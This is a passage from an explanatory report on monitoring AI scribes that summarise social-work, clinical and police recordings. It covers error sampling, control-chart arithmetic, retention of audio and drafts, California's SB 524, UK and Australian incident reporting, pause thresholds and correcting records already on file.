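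Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes, since a rise in either could be a warning. They also surveyed physicians about errors. The survey took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, which is quick enough to repeat regularly, though it relies on the physicians' memories.

Automated flags cover every summary, but the LLM judges that produce them miss most omissions. A change in the number of flags can still be informative if the judge has stayed the same, but its provider can update it. The council should therefore keep a set of old summaries of acted conversations, with known errors, and rerun the judge on them. If the judge starts flagging those summaries differently, the change is in the judge rather than the tool.

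Complaints and corrections from the people recorded can reveal errors that no reviewer would recognise, such as the wrong date for a bereavement. But people can only correct a record they have seen, and some will be too afraid to correct it. The council could send each family its summary and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. This could endanger Mina if Daniel opened the letter, so Ruth should first ask her how she wants to see the summary. A rise in corrections may just mean that the council has made them easier to submit.

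Finally, an average can hide a problem in one group. *Beyond Time Saved* examined six published evaluations of AI scribes in real use and found none that reported results by language or demographic group. It recommends checking transcription errors by accent and language first, then speaker attribution, then omissions from the summary. A weekly sample will contain few people from any small group, so the council would need to combine several months of samples or deliberately sample more people from these groups. Samples of summaries will also miss people who avoid a service because they object to the recording, and NHS England advises watching for groups who do this.

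### A control chart

Some weeks will have more errors than others by chance. A control chart helps separate this variation from a real change. The council plots the error rate each week and investigates when the rate crosses an alarm line, usually three standard errors above the baseline.

Suppose several councils share a tool, 5% of their filed summaries normally contain an error, and reviewers check a random 200 each week. The alarm line is

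0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) ≈ 0.096

or 9.6%, so 20 or more summaries with errors would trigger it. If nothing has changed, this should happen only about once in seven years.

If the true error rate doubles to 10%, the weekly samples will contain an average of 20 summaries with errors, and about half of the samples will cross the threshold. It will therefore take about two weeks on average to detect the increase, with roughly a one-in-20 chance that it takes more than four.

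Detecting a change this quickly means listening to 200 half-hour recordings a week, which takes 100 hours and is full-time work for nearly three people. With 50 recordings a week, the alarm line rises to 14.2%, and the councils would need about eight weeks to detect the same doubling.

The chart is also slow to detect small changes. If the true rate rises from 5% to 7%, only about one in 14 weekly samples of 200 will cross the line, so detection takes around 14 weeks. A cumulative sum chart is better for this. Each week, the councils add the number of summaries with errors to a running total and subtract 12, but never let the total fall below zero. A typical week at the 5% baseline has 10 such summaries, so the total stays low. If the rate rises to 7%, a typical week has 14, and the total climbs by about two a week until it reaches a limit set in advance. *Federated artificial intelligence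 monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes charts of this type for software that reads chest X-rays, with an adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Neither chart will reliably catch a serious but rare error. Suppose the councils file 2,000 summaries a week, and the share with a serious error rises from one in 2,000 to one in 500. Four families a week are now affected instead of one. Even if these are all additional errors, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.15%, nowhere near the alarm line. The chance that a sample of 200 contains no serious errors at all is

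0.998^200 ≈ 0.67

so reviewers would see nothing in two weeks out of three. The councils should therefore investigate every serious error individually, wherever the report comes from, instead of waiting for a rate to rise.

### How long to keep the recordings

A reviewer needs the audio to find a misheard drug name or an "mm-hm" attributed to the wrong speaker, but data protection law favours deleting recordings once nobody needs them. According to AusDoc's *Patients should have the right to refuse AI scribes ‘without retaliation’*, most scribe makers say they delete the audio immediately after transcription.

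An organisation can choose between several compromises:

| What it keeps | What it can check | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings for 30 days | Any summary that somebody questions within the month | Settle a later dispute |
| A random tenth of recordings until reviewers have checked them | The error rate from week to week | Settle most individual complaints |
| Drafts and logs, but no recordings | Which model wrote a draft, what the professional changed and who opened the file | Show what anybody said |

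The radiology study shows how a limit on data retention can prevent later checks. The system kept its raw data for 30 days, and the researchers extracted the data from one of their two sites after that, so they could no longer analyse image quality or the software's outputs there.

For home visits, a combination would probably work best. The council could keep every recording for a few weeks, so that families have time to see the summary and object, and keep a random sample until reviewers have checked it. It should also keep any recording involved in a complaint or serious incident. Staff should explain this before they start recording, because they can't truthfully promise to delete the audio immediately.

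Logs are much less intrusive than audio and can be kept as long as the record. NatWest's system records each conversation's transcript and summary, along with the model version, the prompt and the adviser's edits. A council could keep the same details without the transcript. The council also needs an access log showing who played each recording, because a member of staff might know Daniel and look for what Mina said about him. The log can deter people from doing this and help the council find out who did, but it won't prevent it.

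### The first draft of a police report

Some American police forces use AI to draft reports from body-camera recordings. California requires them to keep evidence of what the software wrote. The governor approved the law, SB 524, on 10 October 2025, as GovBuddy's *SB 524* (2025) records, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Law Enforcement Agencies and Artificial Intelligence (SB 524)*. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police force that uses AI to write all or part of an official report must:

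- name the AI program in the report and state that the report was written with AI;
- have the officer sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true;
- keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report;
- keep a record, for the same period, of who used the AI and which video or audio it used.

Suppliers can't sell or share the information, though they may access it to fix faults, reduce bias or improve the system.

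In *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI*, Senator Jesse Arreguín's office says these rules are needed because a police report can affect whether somebody loses their freedom. The digital rights group EFF, which supported the bill, points out that judges, defence lawyers and auditors can compare the draft with the final report to see which parts the officer wrote. EFF also names Utah as a state passing laws on these tools.

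If the software leaves out a suspect's denial and the officer doesn't notice, the denial will be missing from both the draft and the final report, and a lawyer will need the footage to find the omission. SB 524 requires the force to identify the footage but doesn't itself specify how long to keep it. It also doesn't mention the model version or the prompt, which investigators would need to trace an error to an update.

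Ruth's council could easily adopt the rule about keeping drafts. If Mina later disputes the record, the draft would show whether the tool invented the support group or Ruth added it. But drafts contain false statements about real people, and a reader might mistake one for the record. SB 524 addresses part of this problem by stating that a draft isn't the officer's statement. The council should store drafts separately and limit who can open them.

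### What organisations do in practice

Britain's Home Office began using its asylum summary tool before it had finished setting up monitoring. In April 2026, an MP asked how the department would stop inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. The minister Alex Norris replied on 28 April that the tool had become operational the day before. The department already had continuing tests by specialists and an inbox for reporting errors for a companion tool that searches asylum policy documents. Norris said the same approach was "being set out" for the summaries.

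In its answer, the Home Office described no check that would stop a faulty summary before a caseworker saw it. It relied on caseworkers reading all the evidence and on existing quality checks of whether they had considered every document. It gave the same answer when asked separately how it would monitor the early use of both tools. Specialists did check some summaries after the rollout, and the results were worse than in the pilot.

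The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating the risks of AI scribes in English hospitals. Mills & Reeve's *AVT* (2026) dates the launch to 6 August 2026. According to HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, the investigators will ask how AI scribes have harmed or could harm patients, and who is accountable for their safety. They will focus on acute care for adults and expect to report in summer 2027. HSSIB launched the investigation partly because it saw signs that the ways of reporting AI incidents weren't mature enough to reveal new risks.

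Reporting figures support that concern. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of problems with medicines and devices, received only five about AI scribes in the 12 months to the start of May (HSJ, 2026). They covered incorrect information, problems saving files and concerns about consent. HSJ searched the reporting website for the 23 suppliers on NHS England's list and found only three. The MHRA said that people could have used a separate form, and added the other 20 suppliers after HSJ asked about them.

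There have been only five reports, but family doctors already use the tools so widely that more than five things must have gone wrong. A doctor who corrects a wrong dose in a draft may not think of it as an incident, and reporting it takes longer than fixing it. Since July, the MHRA has also said that most ordinary scribes aren't medical devices. NHS England directs staff to use Yellow Card for concerns about devices and local incident systems for safety concerns generally. The local systems pass reports to a national service, Learn from Patient Safety Events. Both routes are for health care, so Ruth's council needs its own, ideally shared with other councils that use the same tool. Comparing reports may show that what looked like one social worker's mistake in each council is a fault in the tool.

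Australian clinics have even less information about changes to their tools. Digital Rights Watch's *Off the Record* (28 July 2026) found that none of the Australian suppliers it reviewed disclosed which AI models they used. Digital Rights Watch wrote to seven companies that operate in Australia, and only two replied. A clinic that doesn't know which model its scribe uses can't tell when the supplier replaces that model.

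Australia doesn't regulate scribes that only transcribe and summarise, and legal responsibility stays with the clinician. In a briefing for parliamentary hearings in February, the Australian Department of Health (2026) acknowledged that many AI products, including scribes, have "little oversight". Digital Rights Watch, which campaigns on privacy, wants Australia to regulate scribes as medical devices. It cited England as a stricter model, but the MHRA published its guidance the next day.

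### When to pause the tool

A council should decide in advance what would make it stop using the tool, because nobody will want to announce a pause when hundreds of staff depend on it. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a paper about software that examines tissue samples, recommends separate thresholds for a warning and a stop. It also recommends that every update have a named person to approve it and a plan for going back. For Ruth's council, the rules might be:

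| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A weekly sample crosses the alarm line | Check the logs for an update and review a second sample within days |
| The second sample also crosses it | Pause the tool for the affected teams or templates |
| A serious error reaches a filed record | Correct it, search for the same fault elsewhere, and pause if there is a second case |
| The supplier plans a new model or prompt | Keep the old version until the new one passes the acted visits |
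| Nobody has checked a sample for a month | Pause until the checks resume |

The last rule matters because monitoring can stop without anyone deciding to stop it, for example when a reviewer leaves or the supplier starts deleting audio earlier. An update that adds functions also needs a legal check. NHS England tells organisations to review such changes, since a scribe that starts suggesting diagnoses may become a medical device.

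Pausing the tool is only realistic if staff can work without it. NatWest has a simpler program that sorts customers' and advisers' own words into themes when the language model is unavailable. Social workers would have to write the notes themselves, so a council that has used the saved time to increase caseloads may be unable to pause the tool.

### Correcting records already on file

Pausing the tool doesn't correct the summaries it has already written. If 2,000 summaries a week go on file and the error rate doubles to 10%, about 400 records will contain an error by the time the control chart triggers an alarm. The council can use its logs to list every summary written with the faulty version, and should first check those where the fault could do most harm, such as summaries about children at risk.

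If the recordings still exist, reviewers can check the summaries against them. Otherwise, they have to ask the social worker and the family what they remember, and mark any statement nobody can confirm as uncertain. The council should suspend routine deletion as soon as it suspects a fault, or the recordings may be deleted while it investigates.

A correction should show the original wording, the new wording and when it changed. If staff overwrite the error, nobody can later understand why a colleague made a decision that relied on it. The council also has to contact everyone who received the wrong version, because correcting its own file won't change any copy of Mina's summary held by a school or a family doctor.

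Patients and families should hear about the error too, even if they hadn't noticed it. Digital Rights Watch warns that Australian patients may be unable to get inaccurate AI-generated records corrected or removed, although Rebecca Green's urologist did correct the letter about psychedelic mushrooms. Someone also has to review any decisions that relied on the faulty record. If a manager closed Mina's case because the summary said Daniel hadn't visited since March, the council needs to correct the summary and reopen the decision.
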